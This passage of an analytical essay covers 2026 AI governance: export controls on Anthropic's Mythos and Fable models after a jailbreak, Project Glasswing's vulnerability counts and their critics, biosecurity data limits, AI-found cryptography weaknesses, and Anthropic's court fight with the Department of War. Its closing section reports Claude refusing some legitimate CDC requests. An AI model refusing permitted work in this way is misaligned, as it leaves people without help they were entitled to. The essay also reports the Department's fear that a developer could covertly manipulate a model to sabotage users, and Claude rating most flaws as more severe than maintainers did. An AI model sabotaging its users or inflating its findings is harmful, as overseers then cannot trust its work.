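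Access returned in stages. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for a group of trusted defenders in the United States, but Fable 5 remained unavailable (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). The order was meant to protect security, but for two weeks it had kept people defending American networks from using a defensive tool. A second letter on June 30 ended the licence requirement for both models (Cyber Security News, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*), and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

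By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupted ordinary programming more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to align Fable with American interests. Serving American interests is a different standard from safety, and a user in another country has no particular reason to trust it.

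The government kept some influence even after the controls ended. On June 30 Anthropic was still coordinating with officials about restoring access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, American and foreign. The company had just lost its two best products for more than two weeks, so it had good reason to ask officials first, whether or not the law required it.

### The pause in November

By the end of November, Anthropic had voluntarily paused the general release of new frontier models because its classifiers for detecting misuse were not good enough for them. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the pause had delayed some launches, and that Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

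On November 30, Amodei announced a separate delay in training. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic had moved the start of training for its next generation from November to January, and would wait longer if its safety work was not ready. The release pause keeps the public from benefiting now from models that already exist, while the training delay postpones the next model for everyone, including Anthropic.

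*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) defends this kind of restraint by arguing that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on the choices of developers and of the societies that govern them. Amodei hopes that careful practices will spread to competitors because recruits and customers prefer them. Investors at least did not object, and Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened that day, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). But both measures are voluntary, so Anthropic can end them when it likes. Whether anyone could stop its leaders from doing so depends on the company's trust and board.

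### How many flaws the programme found and repaired

In Project Glasswing's best-known result, the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software within about a month. Cloudflare, whose network carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them that severe. Outsiders cannot check the total because Anthropic withholds the details until users have had time to install fixes.

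The results for open-source software are easier to follow. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anyone can read the code of these projects, and volunteers often maintain them. Anthropic (2026) publishes the running totals on a dashboard. Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) also gives the May figures for disclosed and patched flaws.

| Count | What it includes | May 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
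|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Possible flaws of any severity that the models reported, before a person checked them | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Disclosed | Flaws that Anthropic or its reviewers reported to maintainers, some of them unchecked | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | Disclosed flaws for which Anthropic knows of a released repair | 97 | 629 |
| Patched share | Patched flaws divided by disclosed flaws | 6% | 12% |

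Neither the candidate count nor the patched count in this table gives the number of dangerous flaws that the programme removed. The candidates include false alarms, and the November total also includes findings from other Claude models. The patched count omits repairs that Anthropic missed, but includes repairs that many users have not yet installed.

Repair is slow because Claude speeds up finding flaws much more than the later steps. Someone at Anthropic or at one of six outside security firms reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is, checks whether a repair already exists and writes a report. The maintainer then designs a repair, which takes two weeks on average for the more serious flaws. By November the outside firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the candidate flaws. Maintainers were already dealing with a large number of poor AI-written bug reports from other people, and some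 asked Anthropic to slow down.

Companies that repair their own code can move much faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That is over three times the number of patches Anthropic had counted in open-source projects by November. The businesses' flaws may have been easier to repair, but the difference suggests that having paid staff with authority over the code matters at least as much as access to the strongest model.

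Slow patching limits what a head start can achieve. Between late May and November 2, Anthropic and its reviewers disclosed about 149 flaws a week in open-source software, and maintainers patched about 23. The number of disclosed but unpatched flaws rose from 1,499 to 4,458. At 23 a week, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear them, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. The actual time should be shorter, because some reports are wrong and some repairs aren't counted.

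In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models in the same class as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. In November, seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, anyone, including attackers, could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks. By then maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The restriction gave Mozilla and Cloudflare useful time, but volunteer maintainers could use much less of it.

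The delay also leaves Anthropic holding a list of unreported flaws that a thief could exploit without access to Mythos. The outside firms had confirmed about 6,000 findings by November and had sent maintainers fewer than 1,900 of them. Some of the rest were duplicates or flaws that maintainers would not fix, but Anthropic acknowledges that many were real flaws that no one had yet had time to deal with.

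Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding, a short code computed from the details without revealing them. When the company later publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that they have not changed. This makes the records harder to falsify but does not speed up repairs.

### Doubts about the results

Around the start of September, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck compared Anthropic's dashboard with its detailed ledger. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found that the dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, but the ledger showed only 202. The ledger also contained 247 withdrawn or duplicate findings, more than the number of patched flaws. This made Garrity doubt Anthropic's claim at the time that 91.4% of reviewed findings were real.

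Anthropic's definitions explain part of this. A finding counts as real if an outside firm confirms the flaw, even if someone else has already reported it or the maintainer decides it is not worth fixing. The rate of real findings can therefore be high even when few flaws are fixed. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, though a slow one. The definitions do not explain why two of Anthropic's records differed by a factor of two. Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice by then, which may account for some of the difference.

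Garrity's comparison of severity ratings is more damaging. Among flaws with both ratings in the ledger, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe. Outside reviewers had found a similar gap in May. Of 1,752 open-source flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, they confirmed 1,587 as real but only 1,094 as that severe. The May report does not specify who rated the partners' 10,000 flaws. If the model did, that total could also be too high.

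Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used program curl, received five findings from Mythos. Three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability. Five findings are too few to estimate a rate of false alarms, and curl may be unusual because it is an old project that experts have searched many times. But the findings show that a maintainer has to sort real vulnerabilities from false alarms before repairing anything.

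The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected to the publicity as much as to the figures. He called the programme "a fantastic PR move", found it strange that maintainers had patched so little, and said that Mythos was no better than other models at finding flaws. One reader replied that nobody could claim this without the data that Schneier accused Anthropic of withholding.

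The evidence on that last point varies by task. Anthropic's own tests in June support Schneier on simple flaws, since much weaker models found the ones in Amazon's report, but not on difficult attacks. The UK's AISI found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated network attacks from start to finish. Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws in Firefox with Mythos Preview as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6, although it may also have searched harder. If Schneier were right about difficult attacks too, the restriction would have protected very little, because attackers could have bought an equally good model elsewhere.

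### Who was left out

All eleven partners listed at the launch are American. *Anthropic opens Mythos*, from heise online, reported that the early users were mainly from the United States, including several banks, and that AISI could also test the model. A European bank without access still benefited when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation repaired software the bank used. But it could not use Mythos to search for flaws in programs its own staff had written, as JPMorganChase could.

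The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, came close to getting access before the order. Anthropic offered it access after a meeting with the European Commission on May 29. ENISA did not yet have a working connection because the EU still had to arrange secure conditions, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. The negotiations also covered how much of European systems the American company could see when officials used its model. An agency that uses another organization's model to search its own networks for weaknesses may reveal those weaknesses to the supplier.

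The June order then cut ENISA off from access it had been promised but did not yet rely on. Talks continued, and by September Anthropic had given the agency Mythos 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*. ENISA, which helps protect some 450 million people, had waited about three months longer than the first American defenders whom Lutnick cleared.

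Commentators disagreed about what this meant for Europe. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* argues that such models greatly help defenders only if access is reliable. An article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, accepts that the dependence is real but points out that countries outside Europe share it, and that the order removed two models while leaving the rest of Anthropic's service running. That is a fair description of June, but it is less reassuring for a defender whose attackers have the strongest available model.

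OpenAI offered Europe access to its competing cyber models. A second supplier protects European defenders if Anthropic turns them down or raises its price. It offers less protection against the US government, because the Commerce Department could send OpenAI the same letter. An open-weight model on European servers would avoid that problem, but it would be some months behind and equally available to attackers.

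Poorer countries had even less say. A small number of Indian organisations joined in June, but Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) could not name them. Anthropic's emphasis on attacks that could affect 100 million people also works against small countries. An attack on a water company serving a nation of ten million would affect far fewer people than that, though losing the company would be a disaster for everyone there.

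Such countries can still benefit without access to the model. One of the flaws Anthropic has published is in DHIS2, open-source software that health ministries in dozens of low- and middle-income countries use to manage their data. A repair protects each ministry that installs it, though installing it may be difficult for ministries with few technical staff.

The programme sent small software maintainers its results and left them much of the remaining work. Anthropic has tried to help by supporting an Open Source Security Foundation project that assists maintainers with bug reports, and it runs a separate scheme that gives maintainers support with Claude. Paying someone's salary might help more than access to Mythos would, since finding flaws is no longer what holds most maintainers back.

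### Giving defenders access first

The general argument for this policy assumes that a dangerous capability will spread whatever its first holder does. Until it spreads, the first holder can choose who uses it. Defenders are a good choice where a few of them can protect many other people. When Apple or Mozilla repairs a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people who could never have qualified for access. In the earlier model, vetted access in such cases can deliver much of the benefit, r, while adding little to the chance of misuse, m.

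The argument is weaker where benefits don't spread this way. Each hospital has its own mix of equipment and settings, so a repair in one does little for another. A biologist who needs a model to design a treatment gains nothing from another laboratory's access unless that laboratory shares its results. Software is an unusually favourable case because one repair can be copied to a billion machines at almost no cost.

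Adding more users also makes vetting less effective. Suppose each approved organisation has a 0.1% chance a year of letting a criminal use its access, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such leak in a year is then about 5% with 50 organisations, 18% with 200 and 63% with 1,000. The 0.1% is invented, but the risk would grow with the number of organisations at any realistic rate. One leak does less harm than publishing the weights, because Anthropic can close the account once it notices. But Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers will eventually need the most advanced cyber tools, and a programme that large would have to rely mostly on safeguards in the model and on monitoring, as Fable 5 does.

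The two vetters, Anthropic and the US government, also had interests of their own. Anthropic knows the model best, but it sells AI to some of the organisations it chooses among and competes with others, such as Google. The US government can overrule Anthropic, which makes the company more accountable, but the government's duty is to Americans. Neither has to answer to a bank in Frankfurt or a ministry in Nairobi. An international body could represent such organisations better, though it would need Anthropic's technical knowledge and enough independence to refuse the US government.

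The grounds for a decision matter as much as who makes it. Anthropic's announcement of the June expansion describes the kind of partner it wanted but gives no procedure for organisations it turned down. The government's letter gave Anthropic even less that it could contest. Published criteria, written reasons and a review by someone who did not make the first decision would cost little compared with the model. They would also help whoever does the vetting, since an applicant that knows the standard can fix its security and reapply. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program goes some way towards this by letting security professionals apply to use its models without certain safeguards.

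Anthropic has also proposed a common standard for judging jailbreaks and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Each jailbreak would be scored on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. The first criterion is a version of the marginal-risk test. By Anthropic's account, the technique in Amazon's report would score low on that criterion, so the standard would have given officials a reason to wait before shutting down a model for everyone. But the companies drafting the standard would also be subject to it, and they would benefit if it rarely led to a recall. A government that adopted it would need evaluators able to score jailbreaks themselves.

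How much any of this is worth depends on the length of the lead. A few months was enough for companies that could assign their own engineers immediately, but most of the flaws reported in open-source software were still unfixed when the lead ended. A developer in the same position could get more from its lead by paying for repair work before it starts searching for flaws, and by reporting the worst flaws first at a rate maintainers can handle. Anthropic already prioritises the most severe findings. It is also discussing with outside organisations how to review and patch open-source flaws on a much larger scale, but those discussions began after its models had found thousands of flaws.

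## Dangerous findings in biology and cryptography

A mathematical method that weakens a code, or a set of protein designs that safety checks miss, fits in a file that people can copy and use without the AI system that produced it. Whoever holds such a finding decides whom to tell. Anthropic could switch Claude Mythos off for any customer, but nobody can take back a finding after sharing it, and the same is true of open weights.

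### Protein designs that safety checks missed

Before making DNA to order, many companies use software to compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences, such as those for toxins. AI design tools can propose proteins that may work like a listed toxin but have very different sequences, so a check based on similarity can miss them.

Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft led a team that measured this gap and published the results in Science in October 2025. Using freely available design tools, the team generated more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern and ran them through four screening programs. One program missed more than three quarters of the variants. Before publication, the team told the programs' makers and helped them fix the programs. The repaired programs caught, on average, about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to still work. The team ran the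 whole test on computers, so the 97% depends on predictions about which variants would work. The fixes don't help at companies that don't screen their orders.

Other scientists need the designs to check the study and improve the screening, but someone with worse intentions could also learn from them. The team therefore gave the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit that sorts the material into tiers by hazard. Applicants state who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms. The scheme also provides for the release of material that is no longer dangerous, and for a successor if IBBIS closes.

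These steps give an applicant more information than Project Glasswing did, and IBBIS does not compete with the people it vets. But the restriction offers modest protection because the design tools are public. A skilled group could generate similar variants, so the restriction mainly keeps it from getting a finished collection.

### Leaving viruses out of training

Developers can also limit what a model learns. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a Californian research nonprofit, published Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA from across the tree of life. Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, other animals and plants. The company EvolutionaryScale removed viral data from the training set for the open version of its protein model, ESM3. Neither developer could have monitored what people did with the published weights.

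The exclusion left Evo 2 with little ability to model human viruses, as intended. That also makes it of little use for predicting how a virus will mutate or designing a vaccine, and it may be less useful to researchers who adapt harmless viruses to carry gene therapies. The loss is narrow, since work on bacteria, crops or human genetic disease is largely unaffected, but it affects some of the people who would respond to an epidemic.

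James Black and colleagues tested how durable the exclusion was by training Evo 2 further on published sequences from 110 viruses that infect people. The model recovered some of the missing ability. Excluding the data therefore makes misuse require more skill and effort, but it does not stop a capable group that can collect the missing data.

The results for language models are more encouraging. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the training data and reported in 2025 that the models resisted further training on about 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of such text. Their other abilities did not noticeably suffer. The models could still use dangerous information that a user supplied in the prompt, so filtering gives little protection against someone who already has the documents.

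In *Biological Data Governance in an Age of AI*, published in Science in February 2026, Jassi Pannu and colleagues proposed controlling the data itself by sorting it into five Biosecurity Data Levels. Most biological data would stay open, and the strictest controls would apply to a small class of new data from which a model could learn the most about dangerous properties of pathogens. Focusing on new data is realistic, since nobody can withdraw sequences that thousands of laboratories have already downloaded. Someone would still have to approve users, and a virologist at a poorly funded university may find it harder to qualify than an equally honest one at Oxford.

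### The cryptography findings

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement on December 5 that they had each separately discovered weaknesses in part of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. According to the statement, they pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings, and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

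*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. Google had also reported progress to the government, though to a lesser extent. The private talks had been going on since the summer.

The public learned of the findings on December 2, when the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of sensitive American government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. The NSA's release, which Tsai (2026) quotes in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, referred to discoveries that AI companies had disclosed, but did not describe them.

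Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, described improved attacks on two algorithms, but the attacks did not affect any system in use. On November 30 the company published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards. Soghoian (2026) reports in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that outside cryptographers examined it within days and judged that it did not threaten cryptography in use.

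Anthropic thus appears to publish weaknesses that endanger nobody yet and withhold those in systems that people rely on. This rule is sensible, but it lets outsiders check only the less urgent findings. For the others, they must rely on officials such as Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who said that the discovery was new and valid but would not name the algorithms it affected. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Whitehouse's agency had learned of it from the United States through classified channels.

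### The reported request to pause

The New York Times reported on December 3 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. Faisal (2026) writes in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that the agency had made the request weeks earlier, before rumours of a broken cipher began to spread online.

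Accounts of what happened next conflict. The joint statement mentions no pause. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies had complied, but Reuters reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused work (Constantin, 2026, *NSA AI cryptography curbs*). On December 8 the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Nobody can appeal against a request whose existence is uncertain, whereas the export order against Fable 5 had a date and a text that Anthropic could dispute in public.

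The agency is also considering formal rules, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The rules might require security clearances for sensitive work and give the NSA a first look at findings. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reports that they might also limit customers' use of commercial AI to look for weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. A clearance requirement would exclude most foreign cryptographers, including many who design and test the algorithms that Americans use.

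Shafi Goldwasser, who received the 2012 Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports coordinating with security agencies but opposes slowing research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) distinguishes caution in disclosing discoveries from slowing discovery. People have good reason to trust a code only if many experts have tried to break it and failed. Slowing legitimate research loses those tests, and potential adversaries can still make the same discoveries. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products and therefore has a commercial interest in the field, but the argument does not depend on it.

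Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, likewise argues that limiting the search for weaknesses could leave consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. The argument is stronger now because much of the internet is already changing its cryptography, so a weakness found now can still influence what people install. The cryptographer Matthew Green made this point about Anthropic's July results (quoted in Willison, 2026).

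The best reason for a pause is the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. Nobody can steal a finding that hasn't been made, so a pause delays a rival that is more likely to steal the result than to work it out. But if the rival is close to finding it independently, the pause mostly deprives defenders of warning. The joint statement describes a middle course, in which the companies tighten security around the findings and their most capable models and keep testing what new models can do.

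### How long the secret can last

Two companies separately found weaknesses within a few months, which suggests that others could too, even if the two companies did not find the same ones. The announcement also helps rivals a little, because they now know there is something to find.

Suppose five other groups could find a given weakness, and each has a 1% chance of doing so in any month. The chance that none has found it is about 70% after seven months but only 9% after 49 months. The 1% is invented, and it would probably rise as models improved. The seven months run from the joint statement to the end of June 2027, by which time Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, several years earlier than they had intended. The 49 months run to the end of 2030. The federal deadline for completing the transition is 2030, according to *NSA urges faster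 move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), and the UK expects its highest-priority systems to move by the end of that year.

The organisations that know the most have therefore set themselves much shorter deadlines than governments have set for others. The companies may just be able to move faster, and the British agency kept its timetable even though it knew of the discovery. Whitehouse expected the threat to remain a national security matter, beyond the reach of criminals. But a hospital deciding whether to pay for this in 2027 or 2029 cannot tell whose timetable to follow.

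Secrecy also cannot protect messages that someone has already copied. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt later. Replacing the cryptography protects future messages, but a diplomatic cable or medical record that an adversary copied last year stays at risk for as long as it is sensitive.

### A keeper that also breaks codes

The NSA protects American government systems and also intercepts foreign communications. A weakness in widely used cryptography puts those government systems at risk, but it also helps the NSA intercept communications until its targets replace their systems. An agency that saw every finding first could exploit a weakness before the defenders learned of it.

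Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew of these weaknesses. There is no public evidence that it did. If it knew and kept quiet to exploit them, the present rush could have been avoided. In 2014 Bloomberg reported, citing two anonymous sources, that the agency had known for at least two years about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in common encryption software, and had used it. The NSA denied this. The US government has a process for deciding whether to disclose flaws it finds, but Soghoian thinks the process favours secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography.

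In December the NSA publicly urged a move that will make its own spying harder, and it did so sooner than the companies expected. This is some evidence in its favour, but the conflict of interest remains. The NSA can still collect messages from governments that migrate slowly, just as it says adversaries are doing.

### Defenders who were not told

Some companies heard more than the public did. Matthew Prince, who runs Cloudflare, said the matter was urgent and that his company had been briefed but could not yet share all the details. Early knowledge was also worth money. Bitcoin fell sharply and shares in security companies rose as investors tried to interpret the warnings, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

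The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets American civilian cryptography standards, published a short statement on December 3 that did not name any affected algorithm. As Soghoian understands it, the experts who know the details have promised to keep them secret and would lose access to further information if they spoke. In the resulting confusion, even the specialist news site CyberScoop linked the NSA's warning to Anthropic's published research. The British agency said the next day that the two were separate.

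Vague warnings also make repairs less efficient. An organisation might have 1,000 systems, 200 of which use an affected algorithm, and enough staff to replace 50 a month. If it knows which algorithm is weak, it can protect all 200 in four months, whereas replacing systems in no particular order would protect only about 40 of them in that time. Naming the algorithm would also show attackers where to concentrate their effort. Many people are already safe whether or not the algorithm is named. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and devices that update automatically will receive it. The remaining risk falls mostly on organisations with old equipment and few staff.

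Wittmann and Horvitz's team could tell the makers of four screening programs privately and publish afterwards, because those makers could repair most of the gap. Replacing the internet's cryptography is harder because it takes action by millions of organisations, and nobody can brief them all in confidence. But a method of breaking cryptography doesn't need to stay secret indefinitely, since it loses most of its use once people have replaced the weak algorithms. People cannot replace their bodies, so someone may need to guard some biological data for decades.

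A body more like IBBIS could still hold the cryptography findings. Soghoian argues that people outside the intelligence agencies should take part in any decision to keep such a weakness secret. A panel of independent cryptographers, some of them foreign, could examine the findings under a confidentiality agreement and set a date for publishing them. The companies could also publish a hash of each finding now, as Anthropic does for software flaws, so they can later prove what they knew and when.

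## The dispute between Anthropic and the US military over permitted uses

Earlier in 2026, before the US government reportedly asked AI companies to do less cryptography research, the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow two uses: mass surveillance of Americans, and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision.

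The fullest public account of the dispute is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic received a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement with the Department worth up to $200 million. The two restrictions applied throughout, and the Department did not treat them as a security risk.

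The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed offering Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform. The Department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept the phrase "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two.

| Use of Claude | Anthropic's terms | The Department's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing foreign intelligence | Allowed | Allowed if lawful |
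| Offensive cyber operations | Allowed | Allowed if lawful |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Prohibited | Allowed if lawful |
| Lethal autonomous warfare | Prohibited | Allowed if lawful |

Anthropic's wording matters because the law may permit some mass surveillance of Americans. If the law already banned all of it, the Department would have lost nothing by accepting the wording. Under "all lawful uses", the Department's own lawyers are the first to decide what the law permits. A court may never review their decision, since people rarely learn that an agency has analysed their data. If the law changes, the permitted uses change with it, whether or not Anthropic agrees.

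Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for the two limits. He objected to autonomous fighting because he said Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the consequences of a mistake. That objection may disappear as models improve. He objected to surveillance mainly because AI makes possible things that existing law "was not written to address", and better models make that problem worse.

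Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit. It could not see how the Department used Claude, or alter or switch off a model once the Department had it. The limits would still have given an employee grounds to object to a prohibited use, and Anthropic grounds to complain if it learned of one.

### How lawful data can become mass surveillance

American agencies have bought phone-location records from commercial brokers without a warrant, although police generally need one to demand such records from a phone company. Suppose an agency buys the records of 100 million phones. From one phone's movements, an analyst can work out where its owner sleeps, works and worships, and whom they meet. If that takes an hour, covering every phone would take 100 million hours, or a year's work for 50,000 analysts. No agency would assign that many people, so analysts look only at people they already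 have reason to investigate.

AI largely removes this limit. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) reports that 20 people using AI in Project Maven, a military programme for analysing video, now do work that once required 2,000. The same hundredfold gain would reduce the 50,000 analysts to 500. The agency could then keep an up-to-date file on every phone's owner, showing whether they had attended a protest or met a journalist.

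The agency would have obtained the data in the same way as before. A rule about obtaining data protected most people only because nobody had time to study everyone. Other rules restrict what the military may do with information about Americans, and officials might interpret those rules strictly. But a supplier that has agreed to "all lawful uses" has no say in how officials interpret them.

### The ultimatum and the penalties

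On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all of the Department's contracts for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision. At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were understandable, but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Department. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, Hegseth would label it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

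Amodei publicly refused on February 26. He had already offered several times to help the Department move to another supplier. The next afternoon, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Department six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, the announcement barred a company selling boots to the army from using Claude for its accounts.

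The Department completed the formal designation on March 3 and notified Anthropic the next day. It relied on a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract. In it, Michael called Anthropic hostile and an unacceptable threat to national security. Two days after the memorandum's date, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

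OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. By its published account, the contract allowed all lawful purposes and limited domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but largely by reference to existing law and policy. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed the safeguards as "safety theater", though his company competed with OpenAI and had just lost the Pentagon as a customer. In June the Department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Hegseth's January order would require any of these companies that signed a new contract to accept the lawful-use clause.

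### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9, because the Department had relied on two statutes that different courts review. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the president's order, Hegseth's boycott and the formal designation on March 26, and ruled largely for Anthropic on August 27. The 2010 statute at issue covers the risk that an "adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin held that Congress meant covert acts, so the statute does not apply to a supplier that openly refuses a contract term. She also held that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it, without first giving the company a chance to respond.

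Michael had warned in a memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. The government dropped this claim during the case and conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for the boycott. Lin also pointed out that the government, by threatening to use the Defense Production Act, had treated Anthropic as essential to national security days before calling it a danger.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., took a different view of the 2018 procurement law at issue in its case. On April 8 it declined to suspend the designation because it gave more weight to the military's need for AI during an active conflict than to one company's financial losses, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it upheld the designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Department "reasonably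 feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security work, according to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called Hegseth's decision a spectacular overreach, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

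The two rulings can both stand because they concern different statutes, but the judges also disagreed about whether the Department had good reason to fear Anthropic's future models. The fear has some basis, since Anthropic trains each new version and the Department's tests might miss a hidden change. The same is true of any developer. Anthropic differed because it had openly opposed some of the ways the Department might use its models. That is some evidence of a motive for sabotage, though a company planning sabotage would do better to sign the contract and keep quiet.

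On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

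For now, the Department can keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business, including its work for civilian agencies. A rehearing might come too late to save the military business, because in September officials expected to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

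Neither court decided who should set the limits on military AI. Lin accepted that the Department may choose any supplier it likes. The *Amicus curiae brief in support of plaintiffs motion for summary judgment* (2026), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued that the First Amendment protects a developer's choice of safeguards as well as its public statements about them. Lin did not need to settle that question. If a higher court agreed with the brief, the government would find it much harder to force a company to remove its safeguards.

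### Elected officials and private suppliers

The government's best argument is its democratic legitimacy. American voters chose the president, who appointed Hegseth, but nobody outside Anthropic chose Amodei. If companies could decide which lawful operations their products support, a country's defence would depend on the consciences of a few executives. Amodei objected to mass surveillance, but another chief executive might object to defending an ally.

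Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the Department, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders then can't be sure how they may use it. As an example, Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Department in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either limit. An officer facing a missile attack could hardly wait for a company's approval. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic sought any operational role beyond its usage terms, but if Michael's account is right, the exception procedure was a serious flaw in those terms.

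Anthropic's safeguards had also obstructed legitimate government work. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests that the agency was dissatisfied. Still, a military unit might not have time to wait for a fix.

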